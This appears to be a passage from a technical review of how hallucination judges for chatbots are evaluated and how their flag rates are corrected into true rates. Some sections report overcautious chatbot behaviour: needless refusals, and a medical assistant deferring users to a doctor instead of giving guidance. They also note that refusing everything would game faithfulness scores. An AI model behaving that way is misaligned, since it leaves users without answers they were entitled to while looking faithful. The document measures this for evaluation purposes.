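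These are good results for 2024, but GPT-4-turbo also had the reference answer. Its prompt defined a good reply as one equivalent to that answer, so the task was largely to compare two short texts. A judge that monitors a live chatbot has no reference answer, so its agreement with people could be much lower. The results also don't show how much the history helped, because FaithCritic had neither the history nor the reference answer.

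It takes fewer resources to rewrite the reply so that it makes sense without the conversation, then give it to an ordinary classifier. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) tested this on dialogue claims, using a classifier trained on natural language inference and the correct evidence for each claim. With the original wording, macro F1 was 61.1. Removing colloquial language changed it by at most 0.2 points. Resolving references such as pronouns raised it noticeably, and worked most reliably with a filter for doubtful rewrites. But careless rewriting can be worse than none, since macro F1 fell to 56.9 when a language model rewrote each claim in one go.

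A judge that reads the conversation history may also treat claims the chatbot made up earlier as evidence. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting replies into separate claims and checking them turn by turn. It adds only supported claims to a record of what the conversation has established.

### New errors after fine-tuning

A judge can be given the conversation and still fail to use it. Fine-tuning raised macro F1 in all 18 of Park and Zubiaga's comparisons, but it also made some correct verdicts wrong. In their example, a reply refers to a diet only as "it", so the judge needs the conversation to know which diet is meant. The evidence repeats the words "Paleolithic diet", which fit the wording of the reply. The classifier correctly answered that the evidence refutes the reply before fine-tuning, but answered that it supports the reply afterwards.

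Park and Zubiaga suspected that such verdicts relied too much on matching words in the evidence. They tested this by masking, or hiding, parts of the input:

1. Mask the relevant words in the evidence and measure how far the classifier's score for the correct label drops. Call this drop *E*.
2. Mask a matched control in the evidence and measure that drop, *E*₀. Subtracting it removes the effect of simply hiding some text.
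3. Do the same in the conversation to get *C* and *C*₀.

Their measure, PPS, is the difference between the two adjusted drops:

PPS = (*E* − *E*₀) − (*C* − *C*₀)

Suppose masking the evidence lowers the score by 0.9 and its control lowers it by 0.2, while masking the conversation lowers it by 0.3 and its control by 0.1. PPS is then (0.9 − 0.2) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.5, so the score depended more on the evidence than on the conversation.

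In 17 of the 18 comparisons, average PPS was higher for verdicts that had become wrong than for those that had stayed right. In a second run with a different random seed, it was higher in all 18. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because six classifiers shared each of the three test files, so an unusual set of examples in one file could affect six results at once. The 95% interval excludes zero in only 7 comparisons (5 of the 6 on DialFact and 2 of the 12 on FaithDial).

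A judge is supposed to rely on its evidence, so a high PPS isn't an error in itself. The results fit the idea that fine-tuning taught the classifiers to match words and neglect what "it" refers to, but don't prove this. Park and Zubiaga call the finding a recurring descriptive pattern.

They also used PPS to choose which verdicts to repair. Even the better of two methods did more harm than good, correcting 17 of 163 newly wrong verdicts but introducing errors in 51 of 704 that had stayed right. PPS may still help a team find examples to inspect.

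### Whether FaithCritic punishes paraphrase

Ghaddar and colleagues also argue that FaithCritic is too sensitive to shared words and flags replies that paraphrase the snippet. They base this on their annotators' observation that ChatGPT and Mixtral, an open-weight model, often gave correct answers in their own words. They say FaithCritic therefore overstates the two models' hallucination rates.

Their own results don't show inflated rates. The table covers three models that were given three worked examples each but were not fine-tuned on FaithDial. "Unsupported or serious" combines answers that contain outside information with answers that the annotators marked as having other serious errors.

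| Chatbot | Set | Flagged by FaithCritic | Unsupported or serious, according to people | Mixed-up facts, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Easy | 51.6% | 55% | 7% |
| Llama-2-7B | Hard | 54.0% | 69% | 9% |
| Mixtral | Easy | 16.6% | 20% | 4% |
| Mixtral | Hard | 16.3% | 18% | 9% |
| ChatGPT | Easy | 21.8% | 24% | 5% |
| ChatGPT | Hard | 22.8% | 25% | 9% |

FaithCritic's rate is below the human rate in all six rows, and adding the mixed-up facts widens the gap. For ChatGPT on the easy set, people found outside information in 18% of replies and other serious errors in 6%, close to FaithCritic's rate of 21.8%.

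But the critic could still have flagged different replies from the ones people judged wrong. Of ChatGPT's 1,080 replies on the easy set, the critic flagged about 235, and people put about 259 in the two error categories. Anywhere from none to all of the 235 flagged replies could be among those errors. So the critic may have caught 91% of the errors with no false alarms, or caught none and flagged a third of the correct answers.

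The annotators' reference answers suggest that the truth is somewhere in between. FaithCritic flagged 16.0% of them, about the same share as for Mixtral, even though people found unsupported or serious errors in roughly a fifth of Mixtral's replies. If the critic also flagged 16% of ChatGPT's correct answers on the easy set, those false alarms would make up 10.6 of the 21.8 points. The remaining 11.2 points could then cover at most 47% of the errors in the two categories. This is only an illustration, because the critic may flag ChatGPT's correct answers at a different rate from the annotators' answers.

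Even then, paraphrase might not be the cause. The annotators who wrote the reference answers were told to paraphrase as little as possible, but the critic still flagged many of those answers.

Ghaddar and colleagues offer another argument, based on Llama-2-7B's replies to ordinary FaithDial examples. FaithCritic flagged 2.0% of replies from the fine-tuned version and 72.9% from the version given three worked examples, a rise of 70.9 points. The replies' similarity to the snippet, measured by BERTScore, fell by only 13.6 points, from 73.1 to 59.5. But the two changes can't be compared this way, because a point of BERTScore isn't equivalent to a percentage point of hallucination. People also found plenty of unsupported content in the three-example version's CHARP replies, so much of the rise in flagged replies probably reflects real hallucination.

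The claim may hold better for ordinary FaithDial conversations. FaithCritic flagged 55.2% of ChatGPT's replies there, more than twice its rate on CHARP, but the human evaluation covered only CHARP. Ghaddar and colleagues could settle the question for CHARP by counting the replies that people marked correct but the critic flagged, and checking whether those replies share fewer words with their snippets.

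Comparing scores on pairs of texts is a more direct test of a new judge. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) measured how scores for summaries changed after two kinds of edit. One corrected a factual error, and the other changed the wording but kept the facts. A good metric's score should improve after the correction and hardly change after the rewording. Scores from QuestEval, a metric that relies on question answering, did not meaningfully improve after corrections. Scores from two other metrics, MiniCheck and UniEval, changed substantially after negations that kept the meaning, such as replacing "open" with "not closed".

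Yet *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tested seven kinds of edit, including paraphrase and simpler vocabulary, and found the same two metrics the most stable overall. A judge that tolerates one kind of rewording may still fail on another, so the test needs several. The paper's paraphrasing prompt tells the model not to omit information or change the meaning, but someone should still check the results, because a judge would be right to flag a paraphrase that adds a detail.

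### Refusals and omissions

Some judges flag replies such as "I don't know", even though they assert nothing about the subject. GPT-4-turbo, for example, sometimes put needless claims of ignorance in CHARP's category for serious errors.

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) ran into this problem with Lynx-70B, a hallucination detector from Patronus. The study evaluated a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. Three language models, each with three prompts, answered 2,989 questions from guideline passages already known to be relevant. Lynx passed or failed every answer, and GPT-5 then sorted the failures into five groups: contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions, refusals and unclear cases. Only contradictions and unsupported additions counted as hallucinations.

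Ren puts Lynx's precision at 0.36 to 0.57, depending on the model and prompt. The published counts imply higher values, from 0.47 to 0.93, if one leaves out the unclear cases. By either calculation, a large share of Lynx's flags were wrong for some models.

The false alarms can reverse the result of a comparison. The assistant's model, Gemma 4 E4B, tended to tell users to see a doctor instead of giving guidance. Ren wrote a new prompt that asked for concrete first steps before any referral.

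| Lynx's flags on Gemma 4 E4B | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 51 | 44 |
| Unsupported additions | 28 | 55 |
| Omissions | 63 | 26 |
| Refusals | 27 | 7 |
| Total, without unclear cases | 169 | 132 |

The new prompt made the assistant slightly less faithful, even though Lynx's total failure count fell. Contradictions and unsupported additions rose from 79 to 99. The total fell because the assistant refused less and left out less, and Lynx had been counting refusals and omissions as failures.

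Ren had also considered gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that had come closest to physicians' overall rate of satisfied criteria in grading medical answers. Like Lynx, it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations, so it failed the validation tests for hallucination detection. A judge that does well on another task therefore needs a separate test for detecting hallucinations.

Rereading the flags removes false alarms but can't recover hallucinations that the detector passed. To estimate those, Ren had GPT-5 check 50 passed answers for each combination of model and prompt. For Qwen3.5-397B with the longest prompt, the estimated hallucination rate rose from 0.97% to 96.0%. Ren rejects the higher figure because long answers often contain sound medical advice that the three passages omit. But Ren's definition counts as a hallucination any clinical claim that the passages don't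 support, so the detector may have missed many real hallucinations. No clinician checked GPT-5's decisions, which leaves both figures uncertain.

Passing every refusal causes the opposite problem. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) notes that a model that refuses every question gets a faithfulness score of 100%. When researchers told ChatGPT-5-mini not to make things up, its faithfulness was highest in the tests where it failed to find the answers. FaithCritic has the same problem. On CHARP's hard set, 12% of GODEL-base's replies claimed ignorance although the snippet contained the answer, and the critic must have passed at least 95% of those replies.

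The four classes of Cho and colleagues' judge show whether a refusal was justified, which faithfulness labels don't. A team using a two-label judge can count refusals separately and report them beside the hallucination rate.

### A short set of probe cases

A team can build probes for all of these errors from its own data. The examples below use the bakery snippet and assume that the user's statements count as support.

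| Probe | Reply to test | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fact from the user | "As she already works in France, Germany is an option" | Faithful, but hallucinated if the turn about France is deleted |
| Pronoun | "It has about 10,000 bakeries" | Faithful after a question about Germany, hallucinated after one about France |
| Chatbot's own invention | Repeats a German subsidy for bakers that the chatbot made up earlier | Hallucinated |
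| Paraphrase | "You'd find roughly ten thousand bread shops there", after a question about Germany | Faithful |
| Mixed-up facts | "Germany has about 34,000 bakeries" | Hallucinated |
| Omission | "Germany has thousands of bakeries" | Faithful |
| Justified refusal | "I don't know", when the user asks what German bakers earn | Not hallucinated |
| Needless refusal | "I don't know", when the user asks how many bakeries Germany has | Not hallucinated, but recorded as a failure to answer |

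Each row needs many examples with different snippets. With 100 examples and an error rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Each row's results should stay separate, because a judge that passes everything would get the paraphrases, omissions and refusals right but miss every mixed-up fact.

For the first two rows, the judge should get credit only if it gives the correct verdict both before and after the change. In the other rows, the same people should write the faithful and hallucinated replies, so that style doesn't reveal the label.

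## Turning verdicts into a hallucination rate

HalluJudge flagged 5.97% of new responses from the five chatbots that wrote HalluDial's spontaneous set, and Luo and colleagues published the judge's figures as hallucination rates. GPT-4 had labelled 23.65% of the same chatbots' earlier responses as hallucinated, about four times the share HalluJudge flagged. A judge's sensitivity and specificity are enough to estimate the true rate from the flagged share, but both can vary between chatbots, so a trustworthy estimate usually needs some human labels.

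### The correction formula

Let *b* be the true hallucination rate, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. The judge flags a share *s* of the hallucinated responses and a share 1 − *c* of the faithful ones, so the share it flags overall is

*p* = *b* *s* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 23% of responses when 20% are hallucinated. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.23 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65 = 20%.

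Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models used as judges and add a confidence interval. The formula fails if *s* + *c* = 1, because the judge flags hallucinated and faithful responses at the same rate and its flags carry no information.

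### HalluJudge's rates, corrected

HalluJudge's published scores imply a sensitivity of 0.181 and a specificity of 0.984 on spontaneous responses. For the five chatbots together, the corrected rate is (0.0597 + 0.984 − 1) / 0.165, or 26.5%.

| Chatbot | Flagged by HalluJudge | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3.14% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.79% | 13% |
| Vicuna-33B | 6.10% | 27% |
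| Vicuna-13B | 7.01% | 33% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 9.81% | 50% |
| Average of these five | 5.97% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.77% | 7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 13.38% | 71% |

The average is close to GPT-4's 23.65%. Luo and colleagues generated new responses for this test, so an exact match would be a coincidence. Because GPT-4 supplied the test labels, the corrected rate estimates the share of responses that GPT-4, rather than human readers, would have flagged.

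Dividing by 0.165 multiplies any error in the flagged share by about six. For Mistral, the flagged share's standard error of 0.13 percentage points becomes 0.8 points after correction. Errors in the specificity also change the average. It would be 29% if the specificity were 0.990 instead of 0.984, and 25% if the specificity were 0.980.

False alarms make up a large part of the lowest hallucination rates. If 7% of GPT-4o's responses are hallucinated, HalluJudge correctly flags 1.3% of all responses and wrongly flags another 1.5%, so more than half of its flags are wrong. False alarms also add up over a conversation. Luo and colleagues report that 11.70% of GPT-4o's conversations contain at least one flagged response. HalluDial's conversations average 4.48 responses, so a judge with this specificity and independent errors would flag at least one response in about 7% of conversations where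 every response was faithful.

The 71% for Qwen is hard to believe. Either the model hallucinated in most of its responses, or HalluJudge has different error rates on Qwen's responses than on those in its test set. Some other published rates are also odd. HalluJudge flagged 8.85% of responses from GPT-4-0125 but only 4.39% from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. Training on the induced examples may have made the judge more likely to flag text in GPT-4's style. But GPT-4o has the lowest rate of all, so this bias can't apply equally to every version of GPT-4.

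Luo and colleagues also measured the rates after replacing FaithDial's responses in the dialogue history with each chatbot's own earlier responses. Most rates fell, including GPT-4-0125's, from 8.85% to 6.70%. They suggest that using a model's own responses may reduce hallucination. The rates may also have fallen because HalluJudge counts a chatbot's earlier inventions as support.

### How a correction can reverse a ranking

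Correcting every chatbot with the same sensitivity and specificity can't change their order, because it only shifts and stretches the flagged shares. If the judge's real error rates differ between chatbots, though, the order may be wrong to begin with, and the correction then exaggerates the mistake. Suppose chatbot A makes subtle errors with dates, while B invents hobbies, which are easier to spot:

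| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 20% | 10% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Flagged share | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 20% | 30% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 20% | 10% |

B hallucinates half as often as A but looks slightly worse before correction and much worse after a correction based on A.

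Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real example of this. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and other language models judged whether the answers were correct. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared 12.7 points less accurate, and a correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points. The 95% interval for the corrected gap ran from 19.4 to 49.3 points in Qwen's favor, so anyone who trusted it would have been confident that Qwen was more accurate.

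The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality by *s* + *c* − 1, the denominator of the correction formula. This was 0.094 for Gemma and 0.382 for Qwen. HalluJudge's value on spontaneous responses is 0.165, which is closer to the value for Gemma.

Fiedler recommends measuring this quantity separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against using shared error rates, but they can still be unsafe when it includes zero. On mathematics questions, the intervals included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate. Yet with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. FaithCritic's error rates clearly vary between chatbots, so borrowing error rates from another system is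 a bad idea in dialogue.

### Using a small human-labelled sample

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the new chatbot's responses. One way to use these labels is to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that chatbot, then apply the correction formula. With *m* labels and a very large number of unlabelled responses, the result has a variance of roughly

[*b* *s*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*) *c*(1 − *c*)] / [*m* (*s* + *c* − 1)²]

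The squared denominator makes this very imprecise for a weak judge.

Prediction-powered inference is usually better. It starts from the rate in the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in the choice of sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a version that can be written as

estimated rate = *h* + λ(*p*_rest − *p*_sample)

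Here *h* is the share of the sample that people labelled as hallucinated, *p*_sample is the share of that sample that the judge flagged, and *p*_rest is the share of the unlabelled responses that the judge flagged. The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets.

Suppose people find hallucinations in 24% of 400 responses, and the judge flags 6.5% of those 400 but 5.5% of the rest. The sample probably contains slightly more hallucinations than the rest, so the estimated rate should be lower than 24%. With λ = 0.57, roughly the best value for a judge like HalluJudge, the estimate is 24 + 0.57 × (5.5 − 6.5) = 23.4%.

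For any λ fixed in advance, this estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is. If the judge is useless, the best λ is zero, and the estimate uses only the human labels. The responses that annotators label must be a random sample, though. If they label only the responses that look suspicious, *h* will be too high, and the adjustment won't fix it.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measure a judge's usefulness by the share of human labels it saves at the same precision. When unlabelled responses are plentiful, this is about the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. They work with differences between systems, but the same rule holds for a single rate. For yes-or-no labels, the squared correlation is

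*r*² = *b*(1 − *b*)(*s* + *c* − 1)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

For HalluJudge on spontaneous responses, this value is 0.095 if GPT-4's labels stand in for human ones, so a team using HalluJudge would need only about 9% fewer labels.

The number of labels needed for a 95% margin of error of *d* is

*m* = 1.96² × *b*(1 − *b*)(1 − *r*²) / *d*²

For a margin of 3 percentage points with HalluJudge, this comes to 3.84 × 0.181 × 0.905 / 0.03², or about 700 labels. The table compares this with two other judges and with the correction formula.

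| Labels needed for ±3 points | HalluJudge | GPT-4-0125, prompted | Judge with *s* = 0.75, *c* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 23.65% | 23.65% | 20% |
| Human labels alone | 770 | 770 | 680 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 700 | 610 | 420 |
| Correction formula | 7,400 | 2,800 | 1,100 |

In all three cases, the correction formula needs more human labels than using human labels alone, and with HalluJudge it needs nearly ten times as many. Lee and colleagues calculated that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the formula does better than human labels alone only when both are above about 85% at a base rate of 50%, the most favourable case, or above about 89% at a base rate of 20%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was accurate enough.

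Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula stays valid when the labelled responses have a different base rate from the new ones, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that situation. The formula therefore suits a judge with stable error rates and a labelled set that is impractical to replace. If a team has to label responses from every new chatbot anyway, the formula loses this advantage, and Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is then more precise in large samples.

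A better judge can save more human annotations. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) combined 30 human annotations with verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet to measure the quality of search results. Adding the verdicts reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about what 48 human annotations would give on their own. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes the GLIDE software library, calls this equivalent number of annotations the effective sample size.

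Judges with the same balanced accuracy can save different shares of the labels. Liu and colleagues found pplx and gpt-6-sol tied at about 82.7%, but on that dataset pplx would save about 50% of the labels and gpt-6-sol about 39%. The many false alarms from gpt-6-sol make its flagged share noisier, so pplx is the better judge for this purpose.

### Comparing two chatbots

To compare two chatbots, it usually helps to label both chatbots' responses to the same turns, because this cancels out some of the variation in how hard the turns are. Gao and colleagues found this paired design generally more efficient on six machine-translation datasets, although in theory an unpaired design can be more efficient. With paired labels, the judge's usefulness depends on whether the *differences* between its verdicts on the two chatbots match the differences between the human labels.

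Small gaps still take many human labels to confirm. HalluJudge's corrected rates for GPT-4o and Mistral-7B-Instruct are about 2 points apart. If those rates are right and people label separate samples from each chatbot, it takes about 1,150 labels per chatbot to shrink the margin of error to the size of the gap. HalluJudge would reduce that number only slightly.

### Trained or prompted

Trained judges are faster, but speed matters less for estimating a hallucination rate than for filtering responses. Luo and colleagues tested 21 chatbots on 18,357 turns each, or about 385,000 responses. At the speeds Yamada and Arase measured, their small classifier would take about three hours to judge them one at a time, and GPT-4o would take nine days. But estimating a rate doesn't require that many verdicts. With 700 human labels, 7,000 unlabelled responses are enough for about 91% of the possible saving,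 and GPT-4o could judge those in four hours.

A filter has to judge every response while the user waits. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, trained a small detector on the chatbot's internal states, the numbers it computes while writing. The detector added a median of 0.5% to the response time, whereas a method that generates several answers and compares them took 7 to 34 times as long. This kind of detector needs access to those internal states, and Fujikawa and Sato tested theirs on factual errors, not on faithfulness to a source.

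Trained judges' verdicts are also easier to reproduce if the judges' weights are public. Anyone can run FaithCritic on the same responses and should get the same verdicts. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work that found judges accessed through a company's interface inconsistent and hard to reproduce. The company can also change or withdraw the model. HalluJudge was meant to avoid this problem, but outsiders can't reproduce its verdicts either because its weights aren't public.

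Losing a judge does less damage if the team has kept its labelled responses. Fiedler points out that a team can run a new judge on the old labelled set without collecting new human labels. The team should also keep the unlabelled responses, so that it can recalculate old rates with the new judge.

Neither trained nor prompted judges are consistently more accurate. Cho and colleagues' trained judge beat GPT-5 on Korean financial dialogue, but every prompted version of GPT-4 beat HalluJudge on HalluDial's spontaneous responses. In the table above, the prompted GPT-4-0125 would save about 21% of the labels, more than twice as many as HalluJudge.

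Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) report in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* one of the largest advantages for a trained judge over a prompted one, using replies from mental-health chatbots. Clinicians, patients, carers and administrators labelled 4,418 responses and found hallucinations in 87 of them (1.97%), such as an invented drug called "Anxiolyze-500". A language model then rated each response on features like contradiction, made-up names and hedging, and an ordinary classifier learned from the human labels how to weigh these ratings. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.717. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the responses directly, reached 0.169 and caught only 9.3% of the hallucinations.

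The lead is smaller than it looks. The classifier had 76.7% precision, 67.3% sensitivity and 75.1% accuracy. With that precision and sensitivity, it would have been about 99% accurate if only 2% of the test responses were hallucinated, so nearly half of them must have been. Flagging every response in such a test set gives an F1 of 0.67. A classifier that used only text statistics, such as length and punctuation, got 0.661.

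At the real hallucination rate of 2%, the classifier's precision would fall to about 6% or 7% and its F1 to about 0.12. GPT-5 as a prompted judge has a reported F1 of 0.15, but its accuracy of 93.6% is consistent only with a test set that has few hallucinations, so its F1 can't be compared with 0.717. The trained classifier catches 67% of hallucinations, compared with 15% for GPT-5, but it also raises many more false alarms. It is also partly a prompted judge, because a prompted model supplies its features.

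Two simpler experiments from the same study are more encouraging. Hussain and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B give a single probability of hallucination, then trained a classifier on that number and basic facts about the text, such as its length. Its F1 was 0.727, slightly higher than with all the clinical features. When three other language models scored the responses, a majority vote had an F1 of 0.370, but a classifier trained on their scores had an F1 of 0.729. Much of the prompted models' weakness therefore seems to come from how their scores are converted into verdicts, which a modest number of human labels can fix.

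Prompting was better than trained classifiers at detecting omissions, where a response leaves out something essential, such as a crisis line for a user who mentions self-harm. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.700 on a balanced sample. The best trained classifier had 0.637.

Two judges can also disagree about how much a change to a chatbot has helped. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* edited the weights of the language model Dream to reduce hallucination, then scored its replies to FaithDial conversations. The hallucination rate fell from 92% to 74% when judged by FaithCritic, but from 93% to 50% when judged by a prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a separate table for the full test set, FaithCritic's rate fell only from 85.9% to 75.4%.

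Different rules could explain much of the gap between Claude's 50% and FaithCritic's 74%, because Claude accepted support from the conversation and tolerated filler. Claude also saw FaithDial's reference reply. If Claude's 50% is right, FaithCritic wrongly flagged at least 24% of all the edited model's replies, or nearly half of the faithful ones. These replies have no human labels, so nobody can tell which judge is closer. Labeling about 200 of them would give a margin of error of 7 points, small enough to distinguish 50% from 74%.

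A team with such a sample can run several judges on it and keep the one whose verdicts correlate best with the labels. It should compare only a few, because when many judges are compared on a few hundred responses, the highest correlation will be partly due to chance. The team can also use more than one judge. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* describes a version in which each judge gets its own λ, so a trained judge and a prompted one can both contribute to the same estimate.
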